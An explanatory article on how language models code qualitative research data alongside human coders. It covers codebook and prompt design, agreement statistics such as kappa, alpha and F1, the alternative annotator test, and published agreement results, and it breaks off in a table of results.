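# Reliability and bias when language models code qualitative data alongside humans

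## What qualitative coding is and how a language model does it

Qualitative coding means reading text, such as interview transcripts, social media posts or open survey answers, and assigning categories, called codes, to it. One code might be "mistrust of doctors". Researchers in health, education, sociology and political science code text so that they can find everything people said on a subject, compare groups of speakers, or count how often a theme comes up. They usually work from a codebook, a written list of codes with definitions, examples, and rules for when to apply each code and when not to. For decades people did this work, often research assistants who had practised on sample texts. Since 2023 many researchers have used large language models instead, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model coder is a language model that a researcher has prompted with a text and a codebook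 to assign codes. It is hard to judge how far a model coder can replace a human team without knowing what the team does, which involves much more than matching text to labels.

### One excerpt and three codes

*I Felt Somewhat Cheated and Deceived When that Roadblock Came* (Simon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 32 Black men in the Atlanta area who have sex with men. The interviews covered PrEP, a medication that prevents HIV infection, and the men's experience of the health system. The final codebook had three codes, shortened here.

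| Code | Apply to | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Medical mistrust | Suspicion or wariness of doctors, drug companies or the health system | Rests on general attitudes or social norms |
| Medical distrust | Bad treatment that confirms such suspicion, for example discrimination by a doctor | Requires a negative experience |
| Misinformation | Unsubstantiated claims about health care or the government | Leave out beliefs that were reasonable at the time, or that are common in the speaker's community |

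Marcus, a 39-year-old who takes PrEP, said that nobody has used the drug long enough to know everything about it, and that in ten years it might turn out that "PrEP stops you from getting HIV, but it gives you liver cancer." A coder has to decide whether distrust, mistrust or misinformation applies. Distrust doesn't, because Marcus describes no bad encounter with anyone. Mistrust does, because he is wary of a drug with what he thinks is a short record. Misinformation is harder to judge because he links PrEP to cancer without citing anything, but only as a possibility. Under the team's exclusion rule, the code also did not cover beliefs that circulate widely in the community, including the belief that PrEP always damages the liver. Simon and colleagues present the remark as an example of mistrust. A coder who had only the one-line definition of misinformation, without the exclusion rule, could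 have justified adding that code too.

Different statements by the same speaker can also get different codes. Isaiah, 29, said that providers make him feel like "just another check", which the team coded as mistrust. He also described pharmacists who offered no help when his insurance stopped paying, which the team coded as distrust.

Each week, three coders worked separately through a set number of interviews, then met to settle their differences, with the first author moderating. The codebook changed during this process. It began with two codes from earlier literature, mistrust and distrust. The coders kept finding other kinds of claims, such as that the government had created HIV, so they added misinformation as a code and recoded. They finally assigned mistrust to twelve men, distrust to eleven and misinformation to six. These counts depend on how the team defined the codes, and the misinformation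 count would have been higher without the exclusion rule.

Coders who discuss a disagreement may end up keeping more than one code. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (DeRegnaucourt, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), three medical students coded a focus group about a teaching tool. When they differed, they could pick one of the competing codes, write a new code that covered both, or keep both because each captured something in the text. Disagreements also tend to occur where codes overlap. In *A qualitative study investigating caregiver perspectives of an artificial intelligence assistive device*, a second coder who had not seen the first coder's work differed on 18.3% of 60 segments, mostly for this reason.

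### The same task as a prompt

A human coder can ask a colleague what a definition means. A model coder has only what the researcher puts in the prompt. Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis*, published an early template, which they ran on GPT-3.5. It assigned the model the role of a qualitative coder, listed the steps (read the codebook and the text, choose a code, explain the choice), showed the form the answer should take, and then supplied the codebook and the text. Adapted to the PrEP interviews, such a prompt might look like this:

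```
You are coding interviews about PrEP, a drug that prevents HIV.
Read the codebook, then the excerpt. Several codes may apply, or none.

Codebook: [three definitions, with exclusion rules and examples]
Excerpt: [Marcus's answer]

Return one line per code:
code name | Yes or No | words in the excerpt that support the decision
```

Most of the difficulty lies in filling the brackets, which can mean finishing the codebook first. Chew and colleagues point out that researchers often settle what a code means in conversation and never write it down. Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, had this problem when they used GPT-5.2 to code interviews from an earlier study of data curation. The published codebook listed labels without full definitions, so they had to recover the definitions from the original dissertation and use only three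 codes that it documented well enough.

The researcher also decides how many codes to ask about at once. When only one code could apply to a text, Chew and colleagues sent one request per text and had the model pick from the full list, which had 28 options in one dataset. When several codes could apply, they sent a separate request for each code, so a single tweet took 13 requests. DeRegnaucourt and colleagues also asked about each code separately after GPT-4o had skipped excerpts and codes, which meant 2,352 yes-or-no decisions for 48 excerpts and 49 codes. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) instead describes a workflow in which the model can attach several codes to a segment in one pass, but must justify each one and return its answer in a fixed data format.

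Researchers also choose how much text to give the model at once. They can load every transcript into one prompt and ask for themes, or send one segment at a time. Lu and colleagues favour single segments, because each code then has a record of exactly what the model received and returned. However, a model that sees only one segment lacks the context around it. In the focus group that DeRegnaucourt and colleagues studied, a student told how her practice encounter with a simulated patient had ended too early, and continued the story in her next turn. GPT-4o coded the first turn correctly and missed the second. Adding the surrounding excerpts to the prompt did not fully eliminate such errors.

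Among the settings, researchers pay most attention to temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the output. Chew and colleagues set it to 0 to keep the answers as stable as possible. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, deliberately allowed some variation. They had GPT-4.1 score interviews with mathematics teachers ten times each at a temperature of 0.5 and took the majority answer, using split votes to flag decisions for a person to review. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, defines a model coder as a specific combination of model version, prompt and sampling settings such as temperature. By that definition, a reworded prompt creates a new coder that needs to be checked again.

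In many prompts, researchers ask the model to give a reason along with the code. These reasons help a reviewer spot a misread definition. For example, GPT-3.5 coded a tweet about the Secretary of Homeland Security as a mention of Donald Trump's family, giving as its reason that she belonged to his "political family". The reasons are weaker evidence of how the model arrived at its answer. Chew and colleagues warn against treating them as such evidence, and DeRegnaucourt and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o applied a code but gave a reason why the code did not apply.

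### Deductive and inductive coding

Coding is deductive when coders apply a codebook that already exists, and inductive when they build the codes from the data. Many projects do both. Simon and colleagues started deductively with the codes "mistrust" and "distrust", and arrived at "misinformation" inductively.

A model can take part in either. For inductive coding, *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) contains a prompt that gives the model 15 randomly chosen interviews and instructs it to propose at most six categories with up to five subcodes each, to define them precisely enough for a second coder to use unaided, and not to code anything at this stage. DeRegnaucourt and colleagues had GPT-4o propose one to three codes for each excerpt, which yielded 137 codes. Scoring these was less straightforward than scoring yes-or-no decisions. Two of the human coders judged 36 of the codes to be "reasonable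 alternatives", which would be odd to count as errors because the text supported them, even though the human codebook had nothing equivalent.

### When two coders disagree

Whether such a difference counts as an error depends on the research tradition. Content analysis treats coding as measurement. If two coders use the same codebook but find that different shares of patients express mistrust, the result depends on who did the coding. Researchers address this by clarifying the definition or giving coders more practice, and they report an agreement statistic to show that it worked. They rarely double-code all the data; *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching* gives 10–25% as the usual portion.

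In interpretive traditions, the reader's own perspective is part of the method. One coder may hear ordinary caution about a new drug in Marcus's remark, while another may connect it to the history of medical experiments on Black Americans, which Simon and colleagues mention when they discuss fears of long-term side effects. Forcing both readings into a single code loses information the study was meant to collect. *The use of intercoder reliability in qualitative interview data analysis* asks whether researchers should find the same codes in a transcript or produce different accounts of it. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, ask what reliability could mean for an auto-ethnography, in which researchers study their own experience. Many teams take an intermediate approach. For *Orff Schulwerk in Chinese primary music classrooms*,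 two coders logged and discussed every discrepancy but calculated no statistic, because they wanted a shared and defensible set of codes rather than an estimate of agreement.

A model coder fits easily into the measurement tradition, as one more instrument to check. Its role in interpretive work is less clear. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, health researchers compared a model-assisted analysis of six interviews with a manual one. The manual analysis focused on relations between people, and the model-assisted one on structures and processes. The researchers likened this to two colleagues reading the same data from different perspectives. That comparison may be too generous, because the model worked from retrieved fragments while the researcher had read every transcript from the site. Part of the difference could come from the model's missing context.

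Reference labels are the labels a coder is scored against. They usually come from people and are not necessarily correct. In *Medical Mistrust in Online Cancer Communities*, a model sorted posts into mistrust, trust or neither, and researchers compared its labels with the majority vote of three human raters on 200 posts. The raters agreed only moderately with one another. When the model's label differs from the majority's, the model may be wrong, the majority may be wrong, or the post may support both readings.

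### Dividing the work between people and models

Researchers save the most labour when the model codes nearly all the text and people code only a sample to check it. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a study of software engineering research, used a model to apply a fixed codebook to the titles and abstracts of papers, and compared its labels with 350 human-coded cases. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, used 250 human-labelled texts to find the model's mistakes and improve the prompt, then tested it on 1,000 other human-labelled texts. Separate samples matter because a prompt adjusted to fit one sample will tend to perform better on it than on other texts.

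A model can also serve as the second coder. A person and the model code the same texts independently, and their disagreements show which codes to check. Sometimes the person has made the mistake. For example, Chew and colleagues found a tweet naming Melania Trump that the model had marked as a reference to the president's family but one of their two human coders had not.

In a third arrangement, the model suggests codes and a person accepts, changes or rejects them. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) describes a strict version. The researchers alone decided which suggestions entered the codebook, they kept reading the raw data, and they added five codes of their own while coding. Commercial packages such as ATLAS.ti, MAXQDA and NVivo now offer built-in code suggestions. In this arrangement, the reviewer sees the model's suggestion before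 choosing a code, so the final codes are not an independent check on the model.

Projects can combine these arrangements. DeRegnaucourt and colleagues recommend that people build the codebook from part of the data, consider extra codes from a model, and then have the model apply the finished codebook to all the data. People would then review the codes that the model handles badly, plus a random sample of the rest. Tang and colleagues propose that people review the decisions on which repeated runs disagree. This would miss any mistake that the model makes in every run, and Tang and colleagues note that consistency does not establish correctness.

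### How the practice began

Researchers used computers to code text long before language models existed. In the 1960s, they counted words from fixed dictionaries. Later researchers trained statistical classifiers on texts that people had already coded, but this took more labelled examples than most projects had. Researchers can now prompt a language model to code text without needing that many examples.

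*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) made the approach widely known, and although the study is now dated, researchers still debate it. Gilardi and colleagues gave the same written instructions to ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, and to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The sample was 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation. Political science students trained by the researchers provided the reference labels. ChatGPT's agreement with those labels was about 25 percentage points higher on average than the crowd workers', at roughly a thirtieth of the cost.

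Two features of the design make the model look somewhat better than it is. Gilardi and colleagues scored accuracy only on texts where two trained annotators had agreed, which removes many of the hard cases. They also reported higher "intercoder agreement" for ChatGPT than for the trained annotators, 97% against 79% at the lower of two temperature settings. But the 97% is agreement between two runs of one model, which are likely to share misreadings, while the 79% is agreement between two people. Pangakis and Wolken declined to use run-to-run agreement as a measure of quality. When they tried GPT-4 on 27 coding tasks from published social science, it did well on many and poorly on others, sometimes within a single dataset.

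Researchers adopted language models for coding anyway, and the models have since changed. On 500 synthetic posts about academic research, Haman found that GPT-3.5 matched 79.6% of the reference labels, while the best inexpensive models of September 2025 matched nearly all of them. The posts were deliberately clear-cut, and three stronger models had to agree on each reference label, so the result is little guide to borderline cases like Marcus's. It is still reason enough not to judge current model coders by the figures from 2023.

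AI developers use models in the same way, to apply written criteria to text, when they produce preference labels (records of which of two answers is better), safety labels (which mark content as harmful or acceptable), and model judges' scores of other models' output. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) comes close to ordinary social research because its model coders applied a codebook of 17 codes to transcripts of how language models behave when a user pressures them.

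## What agreement statistics measure

Suppose a person and a model each read the same 1,000 interview excerpts and decide whether the code "mistrust of doctors" applies. Both assign the code to 40 excerpts. The person alone assigns it to 10 more, the model alone to 60 more, and neither assigns it to the remaining 890.

| | Model assigns the code | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person assigns the code | a = 40 | b = 10 | 50 |
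| Person does not | c = 60 | d = 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | N = 1,000 |

A research team could truthfully report either 93% agreement or 36% overlap from this table. It could also report that the model marked mistrust twice as often as the person did, in 10% of excerpts against 5%. Much of the difference between the statistics comes from how they treat the 890 excerpts that neither coder marked.

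### Seven statistics from one table

Percent agreement is the share of texts on which the two coders made the same decision. It is simple to understand but easily inflated. A coder that never assigned the code would agree with the person on 950 of the 1,000 excerpts, two percentage points more than the model, but would find no cases of mistrust. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects even though their ratings are statistically independent.

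Cohen's kappa (1960) adjusts for this. It compares observed agreement (Ao) with the agreement expected by chance (Ae) if each coder assigned the code at random but at their own rate. In the example, random coders would both say yes on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of excerpts and both say no on 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, for a total of 86%. The real coders agreed on 93%, which is 7 of the 14 possible points above chance, so kappa is 0.50. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

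Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement observed between coders (Do) with the disagreement expected by chance (De), which it estimates from the coders' pooled rate of assigning the code. Together, the coders assigned the code in 150 of 2,000 decisions, or 7.5%. At that rate, random coders would disagree on about 13.9% of excerpts. The actual coders disagreed on 7%, so alpha, calculated as 1 − Do/De, is just under 0.50. Alpha also handles more than two coders and missing decisions, and researchers can give some disagreements less weight. On the PrEP interviews, a team might count a mix-up between mistrust and distrust as half a disagreement.

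Precision and recall are calculated with one coder, usually the person, as the reference. Precision is the share of the model's assignments that the person also made, and recall is the share of the person's assignments that the model also made. F1 is their harmonic mean, and it stays the same if the model becomes the reference. According to *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Dice and Sørensen introduced F1 independently in statistical ecology in 1948. Jaccard overlap is the number of texts both coders marked divided by the number at least one of them marked. It is lower than F1 unless both are 0 or both are 1, and one can be calculated from the other (Jaccard = F1 / (2 − F1)).

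| Statistic | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | (a + d) / N | 930 / 1,000 = 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae) | (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Do / De | 1 − 0.070 / 0.139 ≈ 0.50 |
| Precision | a / (a + c) | 40 / 100 = 0.40 |
| Recall | a / (a + b) | 40 / 50 = 0.80 |
| F1 | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 80 / 150 = 0.53 |
| Jaccard overlap | a / (a + b + c) | 40 / 110 = 0.36 |

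A reader who saw only kappa, alpha, F1 or Jaccard could not tell that this model over-codes. If the 70 disagreements had split evenly, both coders would have found mistrust in 7.5% of excerpts. Percent agreement, F1 and Jaccard would be unchanged, and kappa would be slightly lower, at 0.495, because it treats part of the actual gap between the coders' rates as chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, therefore recommend alpha or a similar pooled coefficient when the aim is to learn whether a coding procedure would give the same result with other coders. The difference between kappa and these coefficients is usually small. A reader needs both precision and recall, or the four cell counts, to see which way a model errs.

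### Rare codes and shared absences

The model in the example finds 80% of the excerpts that the person coded and wrongly applies the code to 6.3% of the rest. If those two rates stay fixed and only the prevalence of the code changes, the agreement statistics still shift substantially.

| Share of texts the person codes | Percent agreement | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.5% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
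| 5% | 93.0% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 90.9% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 86.8% | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 81.4% | 0.42 | 0.89 |

At a prevalence of 1%, the model finds 8 of the 10 relevant excerpts in 1,000, but it also marks about 63 irrelevant ones, so most of the excerpts it marks are irrelevant. At 90%, irrelevant excerpts are rare, and most of the excerpts the model rejects are relevant. Kappa falls again, but F1 keeps rising because it ignores excerpts that both the model and the human leave unmarked.

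*The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) drew attention to this effect, and some methodologists call it a paradox that coders can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa. Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. They argue that when one category dominates, coders can agree often by choosing it indiscriminately, so the test is whether they agree on the rare one. That seems right as a judgement on a particular set of codes, since most of the 71 excerpts the model marked at 1% prevalence are mistakes. But kappa is a poor basis for comparing coders across datasets, because a model with a kappa of 0.72 on one study's common code may be no better than a model with 0.18 on another's rare one.

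Other reliability coefficients depend on the material in a similar way. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists, and 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. Zhu then simulated a marker with that error rate on sets of answers that varied more or less in quality. Across these sets, KR-20, a coefficient of how consistently the checklist items rank the answers, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. On the actual answers, KR-20 was 0.52 for both the model's verdicts and error-free verdicts.

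Long codebooks create a different problem, because coders are counted as agreeing on every code that neither of them applies. If two coders each assign two of 40 codes to an excerpt and have none in common, they still agree on 36 of the 40 yes-or-no decisions, or 90%. If they share one code, they agree on 95%. A pooled percentage would be of very little use for DeRegnaucourt and colleagues' design, which has 49 such decisions per excerpt.

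Kappa partly corrects for shared absences, but they can still raise it. In *F-measure*, Evans (2025) kept adding texts that neither coder marked while holding the other three cells of the table fixed. Kappa rose from 0.675 towards the F1 value of 0.849. In the mistrust example, which has 890 shared absences, agreement is 93% and kappa is 0.50. With only 90 shared absences, they would be 65% and 0.30. With 9,890, they would be 99.3% and 0.53, which is about as high as kappa can go because F1 is 0.53.

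Rarer codes had lower kappas in the prevalence table because every additional uncoded text gave the model another chance to assign the code wrongly. Here the additional texts are so plainly irrelevant that nobody miscodes them. Adding easy negatives to a sample, or codes that rarely apply to a codebook, therefore improves the statistics without improving the coding. Separate results for each code are harder to inflate. Some studies average these results. *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* takes the mean F1 across categories, which gives a rare category as much weight as a common one.

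### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers commonly grade kappa on a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977: 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate", 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial", and anything higher close to perfect. Medical researchers adopted this scale. Content analysts and computational linguists mostly followed Krippendorff, who in 1980 suggested 0.8 for good reliability and 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio, who trace this history, note that Krippendorff proposed the 0.67 minimum very cautiously. He later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard", and a 2002 textbook concluded that only 0.9 would satisfy everybody.

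None of these numbers was calculated from how much error a study can tolerate. The mistrust example, at 0.50, is moderate on the first scale and unusable on the second. In the prevalence table, the same model with the same error rates goes from slight to substantial agreement. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". A significance test doesn't help much either. Cohen thought it trivial to show that kappa exceeds zero, since anyone using trained coders expects much higher agreement.

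A sensible threshold depends on what the codes are for. A recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.40 may be good enough when a model pulls out candidate excerpts for a person to read, but they are not good enough for publishing the percentage of patients who mistrust doctors.

### Reliability and validity

Papers on model coders use "reliability" for several different comparisons. The easiest is to run a model repeatedly on the same text and see whether it agrees with itself. Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, did this with an interview in which a therapist described combining art therapy with ketamine treatment. Three models each analysed the transcript six times at a temperature of 0.7 and proposed themes. Software counted two themes as the same if their score for similarity in meaning exceeded 0.70. Averaged over each model's 15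 pairs of runs, kappa was 0.907 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.853 for GPT-4o and 0.842 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jain and colleagues call this almost perfect agreement and compare it with the 0.40 to 0.60 they give as typical of human coders.

Gemini's kappa of 0.907 is hard to reconcile with its themes. Of the six themes it proposed in at least half of its six runs, two appeared in five runs, one in four, and three in three. Two runs picked at random would agree only half the time on whether one of these themes was present, which is no better than chance. The high kappa must therefore come from other items or from the way the software matched and counted themes. Claude had the lowest kappa but was the only model with a theme that appeared in every run.

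Even if the figure of 0.907 had no flaws, it would not show whether the coding is accurate, because six runs of one model are likely to repeat its misreadings. The comparison with human coders therefore has the same flaw as Gilardi and colleagues' comparison of 97% with 79%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee accuracy and that they had no human analysis of the transcript to compare with.

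Repeated runs also test only one kind of stability. As Zhu notes, they measure the noise in generating an answer from a fixed prompt. Researchers have to vary the wording of the instruction to see whether the code changes with it, because a model set to a temperature of 0 might give the same code every time for one wording and a different code for another.

Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence, because the coders differ more. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can share a misreading. Deciding whether their outputs match also takes judgement. Jain and colleagues report that a theme of creative liberation appeared in the output of GPT-4o and Claude but not in Gemini's list. Yet Gemini's list included "Overcoming Creative Blocks", about a client who got past perfectionism and began to paint, which sounds like much the same theme.

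Agreement with people shows whether a model can reproduce human coding, provided the people worked without seeing the model's codes. Artstein and Poesio summarise Krippendorff's conditions for such a test, which are at least three independent coders and written instructions fixed in advance. A team that discusses its disagreements until it resolves them produces useful codes, but its agreement no longer measures reproducibility.

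None of these comparisons establishes validity. Suppose a codebook defined mistrust as any question about side effects. Two people and three models could all apply that definition perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and the resulting count would mostly measure curiosity. Low agreement is a sign of a problem with the coders or the definition, but high agreement can come from a shared mistake. Validity requires separate evidence, such as whether the patients whose interviews received the code also report low trust in doctors on an established questionnaire.

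### The alternative annotator test

A kappa of 0.50 between a model and a person does not show whether a second person would have agreed with the first any more closely. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a way to find out. Researchers have at least three people label the same texts, usually 50 to 100. They then leave out one person at a time and compare how well the model and that person match the remaining people on each text.

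Suppose three coders and a model code the remark about PrEP and liver cancer. The first two coders and the model choose mistrust, and the third coder chooses misinformation. When the third coder is left out, the model matches both remaining coders and the third coder matches neither, so the model does better on this text. When the first coder is left out, the remaining two disagree. The model and the first coder each match one of them, so they tie, which counts in favour of both.

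Over all the texts, this gives two proportions for each left-out person: ρ(model), the share of texts on which the model did at least as well, and ρ(person), the share on which the person did. The model wins against that person if a significance test supports

ρ(model) > ρ(person) − ε

where ε is an allowance for the fact that the model is cheaper. After a correction for running several tests, the model passes if it wins against at least half of the people. In the trials by Calderon and colleagues, which covered six models and ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt. Results differed even within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model passed for features of colour and struggled with shape.

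The result depends heavily on the choice of ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. In their data, almost every model passed when ε was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05. The test thus replaces an arbitrary kappa threshold with another value that researchers must choose, although they can justify this one by costs and the harm that errors would do.

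Skewed labels can also make the test misleading. In one dataset, people rating the factual consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model, passed the test for consistency because it also gave top scores to nearly every summary, even though its scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.12 across the dataset. Calderon and colleagues offer a reweighted version of the test for such cases.

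The original test requires the same people to label every text, which large projects often can't arrange. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They draw three human labels per text, replace one with the model's, and calculate alpha before and after. The model passes if the data support the conclusion that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10%. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the 18 models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. When each model used its best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful, passed on 16 of 20 datasets. But under the step-by-step prompt, no model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the people agreed very closely (alpha 0.90).

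A pass means little if the human labels are poor. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and they advise against using the test below 0.2. On a set of labelled photographs where the correct answers were known, passing closely matched accuracy. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, 8 passed. All 36 less accurate combinations failed.

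Most qualitative codes have no such answer key, and without one the test favours models that agree with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that for categorical labels, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views, and a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated. If two coders read the PrEP remark as ordinary caution and a third connects it to the history of medical experiments on Black Americans, a model that never codes for that history will do well. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately when researchers want to preserve such differences.

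### Codes that have no fixed labels

These statistics all require coders to choose from the same list of codes. In inductive coding, each coder writes their own list, so "fear of side effects" and "worry about long-term harm" would count as a disagreement, and a useful code that only one coder thought of would count as an error. DeRegnaucourt and colleagues had this problem with the 36 codes that their human coders judged reasonable alternatives.

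Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis*, instead compare each coder with the whole group. A language model writes definitions for the codes, and software merges those that are close in meaning into one combined list. Four measures follow:

- Coverage is how much of the combined list a coder found, with more weight on codes that several coders found.
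- Overlap is similar, but leaves out the coder's own contribution to the list.
- Novelty is how much the coder found that nobody else did.
- Divergence is how far the coder's distribution of codes departs from everyone else's.

Chen and colleagues tested the measures on 127 messages from an online physics community, coded by four people and by one model under four prompts. They then sabotaged one of the model coders. When they told it to produce far too many codes, coverage, overlap and novelty all rose, and divergence hardly changed (67.3%, compared with 64.9% for the normal version). When they gave it an unrelated conversation to code, overlap fell to 15.6% and divergence rose to 75.7%. Its coverage was still 35.6%, partly because coverage is measured against a list that includes the coder's own codes.

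The measures can therefore reveal a coder whose codes no longer reflect the data, but a coder can improve three of the four by writing more. The scores also depend on the pool of coders. Half of the coders in this trial were the same model, so a code that this model tends to produce can look like a consensus. An idea that every coder missed does not lower any coder's coverage. Original insights and invented themes both raise novelty, so a researcher has to return to the messages to tell them apart.

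## How closely model codes match human codes

Researchers usually test a model coder by giving it texts that people have also coded and calculating how often the codes match. In *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, Kempny, Frings and colleagues (2026) counted 45 such comparisons among 75 studies published between January 2020 and May 2025. Reported agreement ranged from 36% to 99%.

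A range that wide is of little use to a team deciding whether to have a model code its interviews. It covers both easy and hard tasks, and most of the papers give too little detail to explain the differences. Of the 75 studies, 56 reported no model settings, 34 didn't say how the researchers accessed the model, and 10 gave no information about the prompt. Without those details, other researchers can't reproduce most of the model coders.

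Kempny and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, so weak and strong ones count equally towards the range. They noticed that studies with independent human coders and full codebooks tended to report lower agreement, which suggests that some of the highest figures come from lenient tests. Their selection was also a little loose, since one of the 75 studies used an LSTM, an older type of neural network that isn't a large language model.

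Gierbolini-Rivera (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, reviewed 42 health studies published up to December 2025 and appraised them with a standard checklist for qualitative research. Most did well on aims, design, data collection and ethics. In many, the researchers gave little thought to how their own positions shaped the analysis, and some studies used small convenience samples. But a study can score well on this general checklist even if its researchers never tested the human reference labels.

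According to Gierbolini-Rivera, models came closest to human coders in inductive analysis, where agreement on descriptive themes often exceeded 80%. This is surprising, since applying a finished codebook should be easier than creating one, but the way agreement was measured probably explains it. Inductive comparisons often check only whether the same themes appear in both lists, and a model can find most of a team's themes while attaching them to different passages. Agreement was hardly worse in content analysis with a codebook, where studies compared individual coding decisions and found kappas of roughly 0.7 to 0.96.

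The two reviews overlap, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first. Both mostly cover research on OpenAI's models, which appear in 93% of the studies that Kempny and colleagues reviewed. Many of those studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chew and colleagues were among the first to report agreement between humans alongside the model's agreement with humans. They recoded 100 texts from each of four published datasets, then compared the published codes with both their own and GPT-3.5's. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance as kappa does but assumes much less chance agreement when a code is rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 excerpts, where kappa was 0.50, AC1 would be 0.92. The table shows some of their results.

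| Texts and codes | Human and human (AC1) | Human and GPT-3.5 (AC1) |
|---|---|---|
| News articles, one of 5 topics | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Climate-sceptic claims, one of 28 codes | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Trump's tweets: criticises someone or something | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Trump's tweets: contains a hashtag | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Water reports: environmental problems | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Water reports: pollution | 0.59 | 0.55 |

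GPT-3.5 was slightly behind the second human team at coding climate claims and far ahead of it at coding environmental problems. Without the human scores for comparison, it might look mediocre at both. The codebook for the water reports was brief, though the material was technical, and some of the reports were imprecise translations from Ukrainian, so the two human teams may have had different ideas of what counted as an environmental problem.

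A year later, Pangakis and Wolken tested GPT-4 more widely, on 27 tasks from 11 datasets. The datasets were in password-protected archives, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the answers in training, which is a risk with public benchmarks. The median F1 was 0.71 and the median accuracy was 0.85. On nine of the tasks, though, GPT-4 either missed more than half the relevant texts or was wrong more than half the time when it assigned the code. F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.97 across the tasks. Two codes applied to the same collection of political speeches had F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.81.

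Some of that spread could come from prevalence, which ranged from 0.04% to 70.7%. Pangakis and Wolken also treated the published human labels as correct and did not report how well human coders agreed with each other. On a task where GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.3, two people might have done no better.

### Newer models on clear-cut posts

Haman tested inexpensive models on synthetic posts from a benchmark called ContentBench. Each model must label a post as sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, a neutral question or a statement about procedure. Half of the 1,000 posts are balanced across the five categories. The other half are all sarcastic, and Haman kept only those that GPT-3.5 had got wrong.

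Haman ran 59 models in September 2025, and the best ten matched between 97.2% and 99.8% of the reference labels. Coding 50,000 posts with one of them would cost between one and about five dollars. GPT-3.5 scored 79.6% on the balanced half, where several newer models reached 98% or more. The sarcastic half isn't a fair comparison because Haman selected it for GPT-3.5's failures.

That is a large improvement, but ContentBench has no figure for agreement between human coders to compare it with, because models produced the reference labels and only Haman checked them. One of the three labelling models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also wrote half of the candidate posts, and Google's smaller Gemini models took the top four places. These smaller models may be the best inexpensive coders, but they may also have an advantage in interpreting posts that a related model wrote.

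### Newer models on interviews and a focus group

Agreement with human coders is much lower on real transcripts. In Tang and colleagues' study of mathematics teachers, GPT-4.1 scored 60 interview transcripts on four ideas, such as whether the teacher saw that two quantities change together. It gave each idea 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial evidence or 2 for explicit evidence. Two experts had scored the same transcripts and settled their differences by discussion.

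| Prompt | Scores matching the experts' | Kappa | Transcripts with all four scores right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, with examples | 69% | 0.43 | 28% |
| Refined instructions and examples | 76% | 0.49 | 33% |
| Refined, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 0.60 | 47% |
| The same, majority of ten runs | 81% | 0.61 | 45% |

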